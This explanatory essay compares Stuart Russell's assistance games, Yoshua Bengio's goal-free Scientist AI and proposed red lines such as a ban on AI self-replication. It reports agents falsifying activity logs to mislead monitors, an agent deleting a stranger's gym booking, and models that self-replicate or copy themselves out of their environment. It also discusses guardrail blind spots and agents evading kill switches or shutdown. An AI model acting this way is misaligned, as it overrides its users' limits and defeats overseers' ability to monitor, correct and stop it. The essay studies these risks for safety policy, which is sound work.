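A machine that serves several people also has to decide how much each person's preferences count. Russell's slides start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everybody has the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of everybody's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If they are equal, the machine should give everything to a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for someone who enjoys everything far more than other people do.

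People may also lie to such a machine. A single person playing an assistance game generally has no reason to deceive the robot, because it is trying to maximise her payoff. But in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, the robot maximises a combination of several people's payoffs, while each person cares only about her own.

Suppose a robot cooks for Alice, Bob and Carol, and makes whichever dish most of them say they like best, choosing at random if there is a tie. Bob says curry and Carol says fish. Alice values pizza at 0.6, curry at 0.4 and fish at 0. If she says pizza, there is a three-way tie, and the expected value of the meal to her is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. If she says curry, the robot makes curry, which she values at 0.4, so she lies about her favourite.

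A cleverer rule would not remove the problem entirely. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people care much less about what they do while the robot is learning than about what it does afterwards. If the rule involves no chance, then not everyone can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless there are only two possible outcomes or one person decides everything. In a simulated grid world, they had a robot learn one reward function from two people's demonstrations. One person did best by behaving naturally when the other had similar tastes, but did better by giving a misleading demonstration when their tastes were very different.

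People have less reason to lie if lying means giving up something they want. Suppose each of the three cooks for the household ten times while the robot watches, and the robot then cooks 30 dinners, counting the dish each person cooked most often as their favourite. Alice has to make curry at least six times to pass it off as her favourite, and she loses 0.2 each time because she would rather have eaten pizza. She loses 1.2 in total but gains 0.067 from each of the robot's 30 dinners, or about 2, so she still lies. With 20 demonstrations each, she would have to make curry 11 times and lose 2.2, so she makes pizza. Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough demonstrations, people don't benefit from misrepresenting their favourites in most of them.

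Honest demonstrations can still mislead the robot about how much people care. Suppose Alice and Bob value fish at 0.51 and curry at 0.49, while Carol values curry at 1 and fish at 0. If nobody makes mistakes, the robot sees two people who always choose fish and one who always chooses curry, so it makes fish. Fish has a total value of 1.02, while curry would have had 1.98. The robot could do better if people were less consistent, because Alice and Bob would then choose curry almost half the time and the robot could infer that they only slightly preferred fish.

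In his 2024 talk, Russell said he expected that many machines all playing assistance games would cooperate with one another to help people, but that nobody had yet properly formulated and proved this.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Better models of humans could handle Alice's weak will, and separate scores could handle her job offers. But no fact about her preferences determines whether a machine may change them or how it should weigh them against Bob's. These two objections defeat the first premise as Russell states it, because "satisfy human preferences" doesn't specify what a machine should do until somebody adds rules for changing preferences and for conflicts between people.

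Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another, which people construct from their values and reasons. A machine that learned the rankings without the reasons would probably extend them to new situations in ways people wouldn't endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like it themselves.

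The standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would still learn what its user wants and remain unsure about it, as Russell proposes. It would also leave hard choices to the user, let her values change without manipulating her, and refuse to harm other people.

Spizzirri goes further, objecting that an assistance game lets a machine be uncertain about which utility function Alice has, but not about whether she has one. If her values have no common measure, the machine is estimating something that doesn't exist. Spizzirri also argues that facts about what people choose can't establish what a machine ought to do, and that any fixed description of values will go out of date as AI changes the world. For example, an assistant might ask for consent before every important step, but get it only because its user has grown emotionally attached to it.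 Spizzirri calls Russell's approach "a genuine structural improvement", but thinks it is too closed to revision.

Russell can answer part of this. He told Noema that nobody he knows in alignment believes there is a single universal set of human values to put into a machine. He can also accept that behaviour doesn't show what ought to happen, because he chose the principle of serving people's preferences rather than inferring it from data. The separate scores that Benavoli and his co-authors use partly answer the objection about utility functions. But a machine can't question the framework its designers gave it, and Spizzirri admits that nobody knows whether it's possible to build one that could.

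A machine that follows Russell's principles would often behave like one that follows the standards of a good assistant, but for different reasons. Suppose Alice asks for something that would benefit her by 10 and harm Bob by 6. A machine that adds up preferences with equal weights would do it, while a good assistant would refuse if its role forbade that kind of harm. Most people would probably prefer the assistant here, but somebody would have to set its standards and could leave something out.

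## Giving up agency, and how far Russell goes along with it

A machine that only answers questions doesn't have to decide whether Alice's interests outweigh Bob's, or whether it may change what either of them wants. Whoever uses its answers makes those decisions. Bengio's Scientist AI is based on this idea. It explains and predicts, and people decide what to do.

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

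Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose a coastal city wants to reduce its flood risk by either building a sea wall across its harbour or restoring the salt marsh outside it. The city asks Scientist AI how likely a serious flood would be over the next fifty years with each option.

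The world model scores each theory on how well it explains the data and how short it is. Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. Suppose two theories remain. One has a probability of 0.75 and says the polar ice melts slowly, and the other has a probability of 0.25 and says it melts fast.

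| Chance of a serious flood | Slow melt (0.75) | Fast melt (0.25) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sea wall | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| With the salt marsh | 4% | 28% | 10% |

The inference machine reports the averages, whereas a network trained in the usual way might rely entirely on the slow-melt theory and report 1 and 4 per cent. The city would then underestimate how much the wall helps. No computer could consider every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

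Scientist AI also has to distinguish what people write from what is true. Suppose a contractor wrote that the city's sea wall was sound. The training data would record only that the contractor wrote this. The system would have to estimate the probability that the wall is sound, allowing for the possibility that the contractor called it sound to get paid. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares current training to teaching an actor to imitate or please people. He would rather train a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say things.

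Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three components of agency to escape human control, and Scientist AI keeps only intelligence in full. Its only possible action is to give probabilities, and it has no goals, in the sense that it doesn't prefer one outcome in the world to another. This standard is strict, because even a classifier that gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference by their definition. A flood alarm that counted a missed flood as twice as bad as a false alarm would therefore fail the test, although most cities would want that weighting. With Scientist AI, somebody would have to apply the weighting outside the predictor, when deciding what to do with the probability.

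### The same flood plan from an assistant

A machine playing an assistance game would consult the residents, choose a plan and place the contracts itself. Suppose the wall and the marsh cost the same to build, a serious flood would be a loss of 1,000 points for the city, and the wall would ruin the harbour. The marsh has a 10 per cent chance of a flood, so its expected loss is 100 points. The wall's expected loss is 20 points plus whatever the harbour is worth to residents.

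The assistant doesn't know how much the harbour is worth to the residents. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a value of 40 points and 0.3 to a value of 140, for an average of 70. The expected loss is then 90 for the wall and 100 for the marsh, so an assistant that couldn't ask would build the wall. If it asks first, it can build the wall when the harbour is worth 40 and restore the marsh when it is worth 140, which lowers the expected loss to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72. It should consult the residents as long as doing so adds less than 18 points of loss.

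| | Scientist AI | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Probabilities for each plan | Questions to residents, then building work |
| Who acts | The city council | The assistant, unless somebody stops it |
| What it is unsure about | The ice, the sea, the effects of each plan | All of these, and what residents want |
| How it fails | It forecasts badly, or nobody asks the right question | It forecasts badly, or misreads the residents and acts on the mistake |

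The council could ask Scientist AI how much the residents care about the harbour, since this is partly a question of fact. Unlike with an AI agent, nothing happens until the council acts on the answer.

Suppose the wall would push the water towards a village along the coast. If the council doesn't think to ask about the village, Scientist AI has no reason to mention it. A good assistant would, if the villagers' preferences were among those it served. But suppose the fishermen never come to consultations. The assistant might conclude that nobody cares much about the harbour and start on the wall, and when the fishermen blocked the road it might treat their protest as noise. A council with good forecasts can ignore the fishermen too, but the city can vote the council out.

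### What a predictor doesn't need

A predictor without goals has no reason to resist shutdown, and Bengio pointed out in his 2025 talk that every scenario where people lose control of AI involves agents. A single wrong sign made Carey's robot resist correction. A similar error in Scientist AI would give the city a bad forecast, but the system would have no reason to stop engineers from fixing it. Its designers also don't have to work out how human behaviour reflects human preferences, or worry about what the machine will do once it has nothing left to learn about those preferences.

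They do have to make sure that training hasn't given it a goal by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical argument that this is very unlikely. Their central requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety filter, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit. They then prove that

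P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

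They offer this figure as an illustration and don't assume independence in the proof. It's good that they don't, because errors often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anybody might make all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a thousand had learned this, the figure would be one in a thousand. The paper is about hidden goals, so it leaves out honest mistakes due to poor data, but these would harm users just as much.

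Nobody can measure R directly either. Almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers couldn't collect a sample of those that do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests could show that R is too large but never that it is small enough. Even so, their argument improves on the simple claim that a question-answerer is harmless, because it identifies the two quantities critics should challenge.

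They justify a small C by the rule that training must ignore consequences. A system rewarded for being right about the future could do better by making the future easier to predict, and the rule removes that incentive. The rule also binds the developers, who may train the predictor only on a fixed set of data and can't choose between two finished versions by checking which made better predictions after release. A company would find this hard to follow, since it would normally keep whichever version its customers preferred.

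Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Suppose families will leave the harbour district if the city publishes a forecast that they will leave, and stay if it publishes one that they will stay. Either forecast would be accurate, so the predictor could give either if accuracy were the only criterion. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Their 2026 paper lets the software around the predictor choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that auditors can inspect, such as taking the one with the lower risk of harm. This prevents the predictor from making a hidden choice, but somebody still has to write the rule, which may determine whether the families leave.

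### Turning answers into actions

The most common objection is that anyone can turn a question-answering predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how in their 2025 paper. A program queries the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries out that action, feeds back the result, and repeats the process.

Suppose the city wants its wall by 2035 and builds a loop like this. The predictor estimates a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time if the residents get a proper consultation, and 80 per cent if they get a notice falsely telling them that the consultation has closed. Both are the predictor's best estimates. The loop sends the false notice because its only goal is to finish by 2035. The few lines of code in the loop have reintroduced the King Midas problem, and an accurate predictor makes it worse.

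Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. They admit that technical measures won't be enough against people who want to misuse the system, and call for security, regulation and treaties as well. But deliberate misuse is a problem for any capable AI system, since somebody could also remove the uncertainty from an assistant and give it a fixed goal. The predictor's particular weakness is that even people with good intentions have a reason to build the loop, because they want the wall finished.

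The demand for agents is strong. Bengio said companies are investing in them because "that's where they can make the fast buck", according to Fortune (2026). Russell estimated in 2024 that human-level AI would be worth at least 15 quadrillion dollars, and compared this value to a magnetic force that gets harder to resist as the technology gets closer.

One reply is that people can get much of what they want without agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that research can run as a cycle in which Scientist AI estimates which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, humans carry it out, and the results are added to its data. In the flood example, it might suggest measuring a particular glacier because the result would raise or lower its estimate of the probability of a fast melt. But a city also needs its pumps operated day and night, which a system that only answers questions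 can't do.

### Bengio's way back to agents

By 2026 Bengio had largely accepted this. That spring, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had focused a lot on predictors without goals and that his way of explaining the plan "could have been better". He said the world is demanding and building agents, and he now sees the predictor as the foundation for safe ones.

Bengio would start by using it as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. Predicting whether an action will cause harm doesn't require a goal, so the guardrail needn't be an agent even when the system it checks is. He compares it to a prison guard, who must be honest even though the prisoner may not be. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

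Suppose an agent runs a city's flood gates under a rule against serious harm to residents, and proposes to send a storm surge onto some farmland. If "harm" means injury, the chance of harm is 0.5 per cent. If it also includes losing a livelihood, the chance is 30 per cent. A guardrail with a 1 per cent limit blocks the proposal, even though the narrower reading would allow it. Russell's assistant would also be unsure how much the farmers' losses matter, but it would weigh them against the damage to the city and might ask before opening the gates.

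Blocking an action makes people safer only if doing nothing is safe. During a storm, the agent running the flood gates may have no cautious option, because a surge kept off the farmland may go into the city. The 2026 paper measures how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it. It acknowledges that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs some cautious action to fall back on.

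A guardrail can also fail because the agent finds its blind spots. If it wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 5,000 different versions of a harmful plan has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues therefore required in 2025 that the guardrail be at least as capable as the agent. In the 2026 interview, Bengio said that the guardrail could work with less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm.

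In the longer term, he proposes building the agent and the guardrail together as one neural network, which would estimate both how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely and how likely it is to cause harm. The network would also estimate how reliable these estimates are, and training would keep the agent away from plans whose harm estimate is unreliable. This is a sensible response to the problem of blind spots, but it helps only when the same developer controls both parts. Another developer's agent could still search for gaps in the guardrail.

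LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction and says the mathematical argument doesn't cover them. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero couldn't afford to train a full agent on the scale of the leading companies, though he thinks the cost would be similar to theirs. By September it had received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

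Bengio still considers ordinary agents the central threat. In his September post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues that their misbehaviour could become more severe as they become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The same month, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss several recent failures. In the most mundane one, a man in Australia asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't put them back.

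A guardrail could have prevented this if it had checked the agent's test as well as its final plan. An assistant should have asked first, because it couldn't be sure that its user wanted to get ahead this way. But if the assistant served only its user, and he wouldn't have minded, it might have removed the stranger anyway. The guardrail works better here because it doesn't depend on what the user wants, as long as its definition of harm includes losing a place in a queue.

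Lu and Bengio no longer rely on the guardrail alone. In tests at OpenAI, some agents had learned to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a record would assess the wrong action. Lu and Bengio would also limit which tools an agent can use, have independent software check its work, and copy its activity to a separate monitor through a one-way channel. The predictor in their design still pursues no goals, while a surrounding program receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes the actions.

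Bengio and Russell have therefore moved closer together than the contrast between agents and non-agents suggests, since both would now build agents that are unsure about something important. Russell's agent would be unsure what people want, and would use this uncertainty to decide what to do and when to ask. Bengio's would take its goal from the user and use its uncertainty about whether a plan is harmful to decide what not to do. Only Russell's agent has a reason to question a goal that is harmless but badly chosen. However, if it misreads everybody's preferences, it lacks the separate check that Bengio's has, which doesn't depend on them.

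### Russell's support for a ban

Russell's position is also mixed. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that Russell and Bengio co-wrote, proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen and colleagues worry most about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods much better than people do. If humans can withhold such an agent's reward, it has a strong incentive to take away their control over the reward when it gets the chance. They say that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They would therefore rather stop developers from building such an agent than rely on testing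 it afterwards.

The article's abstract makes no exception for agents that are unsure of their goals, and a capable assistant would plan for the long term. Shah's hypothetical assistant would spend a thousand years learning one fact if the fact mattered enough. Even the flood assistant has to plan fifty years ahead. On a plain reading, the ban would cover both if they were capable enough.

The reasons for the ban apply only partly. An assistant that works as intended treats human feedback only as evidence, so the argument about withheld rewards doesn't apply, but the argument about testing still does. Suppose one capable assistant in ten has a serious error in its model of people, and tests catch a fifth of these. An assistant that passes still has about an 8 per cent chance of being faulty. A regulator could reasonably refuse to allow any of them until there was a better way to identify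 the faulty ones.

Russell would probably accept this, because he doesn't want to rely on testing either. In his 2024 talk he called for machines that are safe by construction and come with mathematical guarantees. He can consistently support both the ban and assistants if the ban lasts until developers can provide such guarantees, but nobody can yet provide them for an assistant that serves real people. Bengio has also backed the ban, and it could forbid the agents he eventually hopes to build as well as Russell's assistants.

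Such a rule would have to apply to whole systems, because a law that covered only the predictor would miss any planning done with its predictions. Scientist AI can predict a flood fifty years from now without planning anything, but the loop that uses it to get the wall built does plan.

Russell hasn't become more relaxed about agents since. At a summit in November 2026, he asked who stays in control as agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

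### Formal oracles

Russell also has a fallback that gives up most of an agent's freedom, called a formal oracle. This is an AI system that only chooses the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. In his 2024 talk, Russell suggested formal oracles as a possible "third option" if people ever had to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff". He thinks they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still be worth a great deal of money, by helping to produce safer cars and better medicine.

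The safety comes from restricting what the system can do. A formal oracle may choose a useless step but never an invalid one, and a simple program can check each step. Whatever the oracle derives therefore follows from what people told it, and Russell concludes that it can't lie or manipulate anybody. Scientist AI, by contrast, has to become honest through training, and Bengio's argument for its honesty depends on quantities that nobody can measure.

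The drawback is that the oracle has no information about the world except what its users write down. Given the equations for waves and concrete, it could prove that a five-metre wall will hold back any surge below 4.6 metres. It couldn't estimate how likely a higher surge is, because that depends on evidence about ice and weather rather than proof. Scientist AI is meant to deal with this kind of evidence.

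A formal oracle could also become part of an agent. Somebody could write a model of the city, ask the oracle for a proof that some sequence of actions will finish the wall by 2035, and then carry out the actions. If the model left out the residents' right to a consultation, the plan might leave it out too, even though every step of the proof was correct.

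## Red lines on what AI systems may do, with self-replication as the test

An assistant or a guardrail protects people only if a developer chooses to build one, so Russell also wants laws that bind the developers who don't. These laws would set behavioural red lines, which are defined actions that an AI system must never take, no matter who asks.

### Behaviours, uses and capabilities

Russell and eight other members of an advisory council explained the idea in 2025 in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They distinguish rules about what people do with AI from rules about what AI systems do. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance. A behavioural red line would forbid an AI agent from spying through someone's webcam, even to help with a legitimate request. If Alice asked her agent when the plumber will arrive, it would not be allowed to look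 through the plumber's camera to find out.

A ban on a use of AI mostly works by punishing people after they break it, while a ban on a behaviour can also impose requirements on a system's design before anyone switches it on, as building codes do.

A capability threshold depends instead on what a system could do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two nonprofits launched in September 2025, gives an example from OpenAI. OpenAI says it will halt further development if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This threshold would apply even if the model had never broken a behavioural rule against hacking.

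Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable (clarity). A violation should do severe harm that society plainly condemns (obvious unacceptability). The line should be the same in every place, period and context (universality).

They list nine candidates, without recommending that any become law. These would forbid AI systems to copy themselves, break into computers, help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, physically attack people, pose as humans, defame real people, spy on third parties, disclose private information or discriminate. Several lack one of the properties. Whether a chemistry lesson counts as advice on weapons depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation and discrimination mean different things in different legal systems. The ban on physical attacks might exempt military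 systems, so it isn't universal either.

They also think a useful red line should be hard to comply with. If a developer could satisfy it by filtering the system's output, it would have no reason to make the system itself more predictable. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, had already told a US Senate forum that pushing developers to research how to make systems more predictable would be an important side effect of such rules. In his 2024 talk, he added that politicians must be able to defend the red lines in public, because he expected the companies to spend heavily on lobbying against any such rule.

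### What counts as a copy

Self-replication appears in nearly every version of the idea, but the wording varies:

- In 2023 Russell listed "self-replication" with no qualification. In his 2024 talk, Russell spoke of systems replicating themselves without permission.
- In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. (IDAIS stands for International Dialogues on AI Safety.) Under their line, no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. They count new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies.
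- The World Economic Forum article forbids AI systems to create copies of themselves "autonomously".
- The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

The Beijing statement and the Global Call therefore describe capability thresholds, although the Global Call lists its version under behaviours. Read strictly, they would ban many agents that have never copied themselves and never will, because most agents that can run commands on a computer can copy files, possibly including their own.

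A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter doubts that anyone can draw clear, enforceable red lines that don't also exclude good uses of AI. The commenter names Russell's line on self-replication as one of the few promising candidates, so it is a fair test of that doubt. Three ordinary situations already cause problems for Russell's line.

Alice asks her agent to back up her laptop every night. The agent's own program is on the laptop, so the agent copies itself when it makes the backup. Alice ordered the backup, so perhaps the agent didn't act autonomously. But she never explicitly authorised a copy of the agent, and may not know that she has one. Few people would call an inactive copy on a disk replication, though someone could steal the disk and run the copy.

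A detector that counts running copies of an agent can flag a harmless restart and miss a failed shutdown. Suppose a company restarts its agent at three every morning to clear its memory, and the new copy runs some checks before the old one stops. Two copies would run for half a minute, so the detector would raise a false alarm every night. Suppose instead that the agent set up the restart itself, only to recover from crashes. If somebody switched it off at midnight, it would be running again at three, but the detector would miss this because there would still be just one copy, on the same machine as before.

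In the third situation, Alice's agent is planning a conference and starts ten more instances of the same model to compare venues. Each one stops when it has finished. On a strict reading, the agent has copied itself ten times. Companies already sell agents that work in teams like this, so a law that forbade it would ban popular products. The agent also hasn't copied any files, because it only asked the provider to run the model again. If it had used ten instances of another company's model, they wouldn't have been copies, but Alice would have just as many agents working for her. The Beijing wording covers that case too, provided the other model is at least about as capable.

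Russell and his co-authors object to self-replication because it undermines human control, particularly if the copies can evade shutdown. That reason suggests a better definition of the red line. A law could prohibit an AI system from causing itself, a copy of itself or another agent to run where the people responsible can't find and stop it. Alice's backup would then be legal until somebody started it out of her reach. The ten helpers would be legal if they stopped when she stopped the first agent. The restart that the agent arranged for itself would be illegal, although a rule that only counted copies would allow it.

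This definition fits the harm more closely but is harder to measure. Detection would require knowing which copies exist, where they are running and who is allowed to stop them. Russell seems to have had a register of this kind in mind in 2023, when he told the Senate forum that every copy of an open-source system should have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

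### When copying itself would help the user

A red line applies even when a human asks the system to cross it. An assistance agent weighs everything by what it expects people to prefer, so it can favor an action that a red line forbids.

Alice's assistant is finishing her grant application on a laptop during a storm. A finished application is worth 100 points to her, and there is a 0.2 chance that the power will fail for the night, so carrying on is worth 80. The assistant could instead copy itself to a rented server, which would guarantee that it finishes but subtract 1 point. It estimates a one in 100,000 chance that the copy will end up outside anyone's control and do 100,000 points of harm, which subtracts 1 more, so copying itself is worth 98.

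A good assistant would ask Alice first, but she may well say yes, since all she knows about the matter is that her application is due. In the off-switch game, her approval is enough for the assistant to go ahead. Under a red line she can't waive, the assistant stays on the laptop and gives up 18 points on average.

If the true chance of losing control of the copy is one in 1,000, copying is worth only 100 − 1 − 100 = −1, and the line saves 81 points. For this one decision, the line is worthwhile if the chance that the assistant has underestimated the risk this badly is more than about 18 per cent. That could be a reason to trust a well-tested assistant, but a law has to cover every assistant at once. If a million assistants make the same choice on the same night, about ten copies will escape even if their estimate is exactly right. Most of the harm would also fall on strangers, and an assistant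 that served only Alice would not count their losses.

The red line forbids self-replication "without permission", so its effect depends on who can give that permission. If Alice can, the red line only requires the assistant to ask her, which it would usually do anyway. It adds protection only if permission must come from someone answerable for the copies, such as the company that runs the assistant or a regulator.

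There are two obvious ways to build a red line into an assistance game, and both have problems. The designers could attach a huge penalty to crossing it. But almost every action has some chance of leading to a violation, so an infinite penalty would make almost every action infinitely bad and leave the assistant with no way to choose between them. If the penalty is finite, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. The designers could instead remove the forbidden action from the assistant's options. They would then not need to set a penalty, but the best remaining option may be one that is only barely permitted.

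Suppose the assistant could make a cut-down version of itself that falls outside the legal definition of a copy and would finish the application for a net value of 97. An agent with a fixed objective would do this straight away. An assistance agent can treat the law as evidence of what people want, because people make the laws. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.05 that people object to near-copies, and that making one would do 100 points of harm if they do. The near-copy is then worth 97 − 5 = 92, so the assistant makes it.

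Now the assistant learns of the ban. It thinks lawmakers would ban copying with probability 0.9 if people objected to near-copies and 0.1 if they didn't, so its probability that people object rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. The near-copy is now worth about 65, less than the 80 from carrying on, so the assistant stays on the laptop. Because it is uncertain about what people want, it has extended the ban to a case that lawmakers didn't foresee.

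Each half of Russell's proposal thus makes up for a weakness in the other. If the coffee robot from the start, whose only goal was to save minutes, had to obey the nine red lines, it would not use its Taser, because that would be a physical attack. It would still push into the queue, since no short list covers everything that people mind. An assistant that is uncertain about what people want would probably wait its turn. But an assistant that has misread people can become more certain of its mistake until it stops deferring to them, and a red line still applies however certain the machine becomes. Red lines also apply to a machine whose owner is malicious, whereas an assistant that faithfully serves such an owner's preferences may help the owner do harm.

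A red line against self-replication no longer protects if the assistant decides what counts as a copy, because an error in its model could then move the line. Something outside the assistant has to enforce the line.

### Proof, detectors and chips that refuse

In aviation and medicine, manufacturers have to show that a product is safe before selling it. Russell wants a narrower version of this rule for AI. Nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it, so developers would first have to prove only that their systems won't cross the red lines. If a system crossed one anyway, its provider would have to shut it down and take it off the market, and might be fined.

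In the 2024 talk, Russell added two backups in case a proof turns out to be wrong. Each system would contain a violation detector that nobody could remove, and an off switch to use when the detector found a violation.

Clear definitions matter a great deal for the detector. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and the detector raised a false alarm on one ordinary task in 100,000, it would stop 100 harmless tasks a day. If one task a day really crossed a line, about 99 per cent of the alarms would be false, and operators would soon want to make the detector less sensitive.

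Switches of this kind are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

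All this assumes that developers want to obey the law. For those who don't, Russell proposes to change the hardware. Today a computer runs almost any program it receives. He wants computers to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe, using a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code.

For example, a rule might allow a program to write only to storage slots 1 to 100. A developer writes a program that fills the slots in order, and attaches a proof that the slot number never leaves this range, because it starts at 1, goes up by one each time and stops at 100. Before running the program, the computer checks that each step of the proof follows from the last and that the proof matches the program. If somebody changes the program's limit from 100 to 150, the proof no longer matches and the computer won't run the program. Finding a proof may take the developer months,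 but a small, simple checker can verify it quickly. The check doesn't depend on trusting the developer or knowing who they are.

Russell says that the scheme therefore needs no certifying authority. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, does rely on one. Axios reports that the chips in that proposal would run only with a valid operating licence. An official can approve a program by mistake or for a bribe, whereas a proof shows that the program has the required property. But a proof is possible only if somebody has managed to state that property in mathematical terms.

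To speed up the change, Russell might also require that software be designed not to run on hardware that doesn't check proofs. If an owner kept an old machine to run forbidden programs, fewer and fewer ordinary programs would work on it.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) extends the idea to a chain of machines. A terrorist who wanted to make a virus would need a design program, graphics chips to run it and a DNA synthesiser, and each would require its own proof of safety. According to the news site The Decoder, the proposal also builds safety into the surrounding infrastructure because giving an AI system good goals doesn't by itself protect anybody from people who misuse AI.

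The main objection is that nobody can supply such proofs for today's systems. Russell blames this on the technology the companies chose. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel reported that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw, a news outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan.

Testing is a poor substitute when violations are rare. An agent that breaks a rule in a fraction p of its tasks has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a violation. To be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below p, a tester therefore needs about 3/p clean tests. With 3,000 clean tests, the tester can be that confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but an agent doing ten million tasks a day could still commit nearly 10,000 violations daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion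 clean tests, and the result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way in use as in tests.

A partial answer is to prove something about the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. If Alice's agent can act only through a small program with twelve commands, such as reading her calendar, engineers might be able to prove that none of the commands releases the agent's files. They wouldn't have to understand the neural network. But the more useful an agent is, the less such a proof can cover. An agent that writes and runs its own software needs a command that can do almost anything, and an agent that can send email could ask a person to copy it.

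Russell's position allows for something weaker than mathematical proof. The IDAIS statement says that developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems won't cross the lines, and accepts rigorous tests or quantitative guarantees as well as proofs. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard but also allows a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Regulators already accept such arguments for aircraft and medicines. This weaker standard could be applied now, but it requires the regulator's judgement, which proof-carrying code was supposed to make unnecessary.

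### Tests of self-replication

In late 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in half of its trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine out of ten. In 2025 the same group tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers also reported cases of a system copying itself out of its environment without an explicit instruction.

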